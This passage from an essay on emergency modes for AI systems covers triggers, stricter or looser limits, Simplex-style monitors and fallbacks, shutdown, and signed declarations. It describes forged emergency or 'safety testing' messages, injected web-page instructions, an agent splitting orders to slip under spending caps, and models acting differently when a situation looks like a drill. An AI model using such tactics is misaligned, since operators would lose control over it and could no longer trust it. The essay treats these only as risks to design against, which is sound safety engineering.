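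None of these is reliable enough alone, but a trigger could require two out of three. Suppose each of three quantities crosses its threshold on 1% of ordinary days and in 80% of crises, independently of the others. At least two would cross on about 0.03% of ordinary days, or once in nine years, and in about 90% of crises. The combination would therefore produce fewer false alarms and detect more crises than any single quantity, and a company would have to distort two numbers to manipulate it. Real quantities would be less independent. A large festival might produce both a queue of help requests and many cars in fallback, so the third quantity should come from outside the company, such as a power alert.

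Choosing the thresholds would take data that no single company has. Gomez and Machado note that spotting a pattern across developers requires shared definitions of an incident and agreements to exchange data. But some state-run influence campaigns they examined left no signal in any developer's systems, and only intelligence agencies and investigative journalists found them. A numerical trigger based on developers' data would have missed those campaigns, so someone would still need the authority to act on outside reports.

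## What would an emergency mode change in an AI system?

An emergency mode could do anything from changing only the facts an AI system receives to shutting the system down. In between, it could make the system consult people more often, stop it from learning from new data, limit what it may do or spend, or hand its work to something simpler. More severe changes are not always safer, because people may depend on a system most during a crisis.

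### Facts, questions and retraining

The mildest change is to give the system facts about the crisis. The organisation that runs it can add a few lines to the model's instructions, for example to say which area has lost power, or add documents to a collection the model searches. Waymo's outage messages do this for cars. Medical tools may already have a way to receive such facts. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI began offering healthcare versions of its models in November 2026 that can search a dedicated index of medical evidence. If health officials could add notices about a new disease to such an index, hospitals' tools could find them the same day.

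Facts can do harm if they are wrong, out of date or too broad. If a notice about unsafe tap water omits the affected district, a chatbot may tell thousands of people to buy bottled water they don't need. A model may also repeat a fact correctly without acting on it, as some models did with the current year.

A stronger change is to adjust how often an AI agent asks a person before acting. Asking more often seems cautious, but it can be a mistake. Suppose a wrong action does harm E, a question costs A in staff time, and staff always know the right answer. The agent should then ask whenever its confidence is below

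1 − A/E.

If a wrong action is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary question, the agent should act without asking only when it is at least 95% confident. In a crisis, errors might become twice as bad, while staff are so busy that each question is four times as bad. The threshold then falls to 90%, so the agent should ask less often than usual. Waymo's cars also had the problem of sending questions to busy staff during the San Francisco blackout.

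The formula also assumes that the agent's confidence is accurate, which is doubtful in unfamiliar conditions. It may be better to require approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as cancelling an operation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, notes another drawback of frequent questions: people who have to confirm trivial steps may get used to confirming everything.

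Operators can also freeze automatic retraining, which keeps the pre-crisis version of a model in service and protects it from misleading data. For example, a lending model retrained on the distorted US credit records of 2020 could have learned to rate struggling borrowers as safe. But in a pandemic that lasts two years, a freeze would leave hospitals with a model based on pre-pandemic patients. As a compromise, operators can train a copy on the new data and put it into service only after people have tested it.

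### Limits on actions and spending

OpenAI's rules for long tasks include limits that an emergency mode could tighten. Under the 2025 Model Spec, the user and the model agree on a scope, which can list the tools the model may use, a deadline and a maximum cost. Each scope must include a shutdown timer, after which the model stops until someone confirms a new scope. Any agents the model delegates work to must follow the same scope, any later changes to it and any requests to stop. An emergency mode could shorten the timer, lower the maximum cost or remove tools such as bank transfers.

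These limits can block actions that a crisis requires. On most days, a cap of $10,000 per order protects a hospital from a purchasing agent's mistakes. But if a shortage triples the price of a $5,000 order of oxygen, the same cap blocks the order. The hospital therefore needs someone who can approve exceptions at any hour.

### Handing control to something simpler

In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, a way to use a capable controller that nobody can fully verify. A monitor lets that controller run while it is safe to do so and otherwise switches to a simple, trusted one. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation committee Sha chaired, explains that the system keeps the safety of the simple controller and gains the features of the capable one.

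Sha's example was sorting a list. A fast new program sorts the list, and a short check tests whether the result is in order and has the same items as the original. If the result fails the check, a slow but proven program sorts the list instead. The final list is correct however badly the fast program behaves.

A moving vehicle is a harder case, because the monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. *Certified Control* (2021) describes the recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. The monitor switches at the edge of this region.

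Suppose a car drives at 15 metres per second towards an obstacle, and its simple controller only brakes, slowing the car by 5 metres per second every second. The car then needs 15² / (2 × 5) = 22.5 metres to stop. If the monitor checks the distance every tenth of a second, the car travels 1.5 metres between checks, so the monitor must switch to the simple controller whenever the distance is below 24 metres. On ice, the brakes might slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second, and stopping would take about 56 metres. A monitor that still used the 24-metre threshold would switch too late, and the car would hit the obstacle at more than 11 metres per second.

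The guarantee therefore depends on assumptions that a crisis can make false. A declaration could help by changing the monitor's settings. For instance, an ice warning from a weather service could raise the switching distance to 58 metres before any car skids.

The simple controller need not do everything the capable one does. The Boeing 777 has a complex controller and a second one, based on the older 747's control rules, that keeps the aircraft within the earlier design's limits. In other systems the simple controller typically just halts the machine, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), and engineers must design the switching rule separately for each use. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the principle as separating capability from authority, so that a learned controller can propose any action,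 but its authority to carry one out depends on the monitor.

Later research relaxed some of Sha's requirements. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) tests a monitor for autonomous vehicles that computes the positions a car could reach next. The monitor switches to a backup controller if these positions overlap with an obstacle or with positions another car could reach. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced advance proof of the backup controller with checks while the system runs. In one of their case studies, neural networks controlled groups of simulated F-16 aircraft and sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains how this can work without a trusted backup. The system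 keeps the most recent path it has computed to be safe and can return to it at any time.

The original design also had no exit condition, so once the monitor switched to the backup, the backup stayed in control permanently. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) added a way to switch back and to retrain the capable controller after it proposed something unsafe. They tested this on a ground rover and an artificial pancreas, which controls a patient's insulin. The pancreas also shows that halting is not always a safe fallback, since a diabetic patient may still need some insulin.

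### Why language models are harder to back up

The safe region and the simpler controller are both hard to specify for a general-purpose language model. Sensors can measure the distance to an obstacle, but no instrument measures how close an answer about chest pain is to being dangerous. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) finds that systems built on such models increasingly have layers of safety checks, but typically lack certified operating regions, verified fallbacks and formal switching conditions.

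A smaller model can serve as a backup. Since March 2026, GPT-5.4 mini has been able to take over when paying ChatGPT users reach their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. This keeps the service running, but the smaller model is not a verified controller and may share the larger one's blind spots.

Better fallbacks exist for particular uses. A tool that summarises medical notes can show the original notes instead of a summary. A shopping agent can leave the order in the basket for a person to check. A chatbot asked about an evacuation can display the official notice word for word. The organisation that uses the model can therefore usually design a better fallback than the company that trained it.

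The monitor also has several things to check. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that no single layer of checks can make an AI agent safe, because different risks become checkable at different stages. Suppose a hospital robot has to deliver medicine to a ward. Software can check the request against hospital policy at the start. Once there is a plan, it can check whether the ward is open. Only while the robot is moving can it check whether the robot can stop in time. A blackout or flood mainly affects the second check, so a declaration that updates the list of open wards may help more than stricter rules about which requests to accept.

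Researchers have begun to build gates for language models, but these provide weaker guarantees than Simplex. In *ADMITBench* (2026), a model proposes an action for an industrial plant, and a separate evaluator decides whether the action is eligible and, if not, reports the first check it failed. The benchmark lacks Simplex's formal guarantees. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate for changes that agents propose to cloud computing systems. The gate can enforce the approval procedure with certainty, but its judgment of whether a change makes sense is probabilistic.

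### Reserving capacity and stopping

A provider can run short of computing capacity in a crisis and have to decide whose requests to serve. Suppose it can answer 1,000 requests a second but receives 1,500, of which 100 come from hospitals and emergency services. If it drops requests at random, a third of the emergency requests fail. If it answers the emergency requests first, all 100 succeed, and the success rate for everyone else falls only from 67% to 64%. Reserving capacity for 300 emergency requests a second would be worse, because capacity for 200 would go unused and the success rate for everyone else would fall to 50%.

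Mobile networks already give emergency workers priority, but no AI provider is publicly known to do so. The main difficulty is drawing up the list of priority customers. A provider could overlook a small clinic, or a pharmacy that uses an ordinary business account, just as the Texas lists of critical customers left out many gas sites in 2021.

The most severe change is to stop the system. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes a safe way to stop an agent that manages the power systems of autonomous service vehicles. If data are missing or the evidence conflicts, a supervising program blocks any physical action, gives a short explanation and alerts a person.

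That works if the person can take over. A hospital that has relied for years on an AI system to schedule nurses may no longer have anyone who knows how to do it by hand, and if the system stops during an epidemic, shifts may go unfilled. Stopping halfway through a task can also do damage. An agent moving patient records might have deleted the old copies before writing all the new ones. OpenAI advises its models to prepare for sudden shutdown by backing up data before steps that cannot be undone. An order to stop should also allow a few seconds to finish or reverse the current step, unless the system itself is the danger.

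### How the signal reaches the model

An organisation can put the emergency instruction in the model's prompt, enforce a limit in the software around the model, or rely on the provider to change the model for everyone.

| Route | Who controls it | If the model misreads the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the model's instructions | The organisation using the model | The change may have no effect |
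| Limit outside the model | That organisation, or a company such as a bank | The limit still holds |
| Provider-wide switch | The company that runs the model | A new instruction may fail, but replacing or stopping the model works |

If a model obeys a new spending limit in 99% of the cases where it matters, and 1,000 agents each face ten such cases a day, 100 orders a day will break the limit. A payment system that rejects every order over the limit will stop all of them, even if the models never received the signal.

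ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced on 13 November 2026, has an external limit of this kind. According to OpenAI's release notes, *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the user reviews the seller, items and total, then approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. The agent receives a substitute card number and never has access to the real one.

Outside limits also remain in force when the model changes. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) explains that the safety case is supposed to rest on the gate that checks the model's proposals, so that developers can retrain or replace the model without redoing the safety case. But it warns that a widely used way of certifying such systems does not allow this. Testing a gate on one model's usual proposals cannot show that it will withstand every possible proposal, as it must.

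An agent might also split a large order into several small ones that each fall within the limit. A cap on the day's total would prevent that, but a cap applies equally to wasteful and vital orders. Limits enforced outside the model therefore suit rules about amounts, places and permissions, while the model itself has to apply advice on how to talk to frightened people.

Whether a model should follow an instruction also depends on where it comes from. The Model Spec puts its own root-level rules first, then OpenAI's system messages, then instructions from businesses that build on the model, and then users' requests. Text the model finds with a tool, such as an alert on a web page, has no authority by default, so a business that wants its agent to act on public alerts would have to tell it to do so in advance. OpenAI could send an emergency instruction to all its models as a system message,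 but that message could not override the root-level rules.

An AI system might have to tell users about some changes. Under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, if a law requires a model to leave out something that OpenAI's own rules would allow, the model must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. If OpenAI followed this rule, a government could not use an emergency mode to remove information secretly.

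### Forged and mistaken declarations

Fraudsters often claim urgency or authority to stop people from checking a request. If an AI system accepted any message that announced an emergency, attackers could use the emergency mode to remove its safeguards or shut it down.

The Model Spec covers several versions of this problem. A user's plea that "1000s of people will die" must not affect how the model interprets higher-ranking rules. A system message that declares a "safety testing mode" cannot unlock prohibited content. In another example, a user asks the model to follow new security procedures on a company web page, but an attacker has added instructions that would weaken the accounts' protection. The model should point out the problem and ask for confirmation before changing anything.

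OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI added a section requiring its models to support human oversight, correction and shutdown. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules with the emphasis on character in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. In the January 2026 version of that constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, and to scrutinise requests that unlock behaviour more than requests to be more careful.

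Requiring less proof for requests for caution than for other requests makes sense in a single conversation, where a false one usually does little harm. It is riskier for a whole fleet, because a forged order to park every driverless taxi as a precaution could block a city's streets. The amount of proof required should therefore depend on how much harm a false signal could do, even if the signal only makes systems more careful.

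Software outside the model can provide that proof. Whoever declares the emergency attaches a digital signature to the message, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The software switches on the mode only after checking the signature, the sender's authority over the area and the expiry time, so the model never has to judge whether the message is genuine. A unique number on each message prevents attackers from reusing old messages. Cancellations need the same protection, or an attacker could end a real emergency mode early.

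A signature proves who sent a message, but not that the emergency is real. The false missile alert in Hawaii came from an authorised employee using the proper system, so it would have passed a signature check. Attackers can also steal signing keys. For severe changes, the software could require signatures from two organisations if the delay would do less harm than a false alarm.

People in real danger will often have no signature to authenticate their claim, and they should not need one to get help. A chatbot can tell someone how to escape a flooding house without verifying the flood. It should require authentication only when the claim would unlock something dangerous or change how the system behaves for other people.

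### A mode the model has never run in

The main objection to an emergency mode is that the mode is itself a distribution shift. A model that has never operated under the emergency rules would first encounter them in a crisis, when its inputs are also unfamiliar. It might follow the rules too literally, ignore them, or pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in ordinary conditions.

The objection is strongest for changes that require new behaviour from the model, such as a different way of ranking patients. It is weaker for a spending cap or a handover to a tested program. But even a cap puts the model in an unfamiliar situation. An agent whose orders are rarely refused might keep resubmitting a refused one, so it also needs a limit on the number of attempts.

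Developers can train models on the mode, but if every training example with an emergency signal also describes an obvious disaster, the model may learn to react to the disaster and ignore the signal. Some examples should therefore include a signal on an apparently normal day, and others a disaster without a signal. Training also can't cover crises that nobody has imagined. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company wants its models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, which would help if the models can do it reliably.

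There is little evidence about how well models would follow emergency rules. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the same admission about the October 2026 version. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) lists failure to follow protocol as one way language-model agents go wrong, and describes how to adapt methods such as Simplex to these agents as an open question. No controlled test of a declared emergency mode for language models is publicly known. Until there is one, operators should implement the most important changes outside the model.

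Using a special mode every day would make it more familiar. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (December 2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. Teenagers use ChatGPT all the time, so faults in those principles have many chances to show up. Faults in an emergency mode could have similar chances to show up if a hospital ran it for an hour each week or a taxi company used it in every small power cut.

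Operators can run larger drills in stages. They could first replay records of a past crisis to the system without letting it act, then switch on the mode for a few systems, then for one district, and finally for everyone on an announced date. Engineers can also cause faults on purpose, for example by cutting the channel that carries the signal.

A clean record in drills is limited evidence of reliability. After 300 independent drills without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. If 300 copies of one model take part in the same drill, the result provides little more evidence than a single trial, because the copies would probably all share any flaw.

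A model might also behave differently if an emergency looks like a drill. The October 2026 Model Spec requires models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even in an apparent test, unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that the rule should cover all effects, not just side effects. Because the rule lets someone tell a model that the effects aren't real, a forged "this is only a drill" message could be as dangerous as a forged emergency, so drill notices need signatures too.

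Drills should include the return to normal, since US stock exchanges discovered that their reopening plans differed only when they prepared to practise them.
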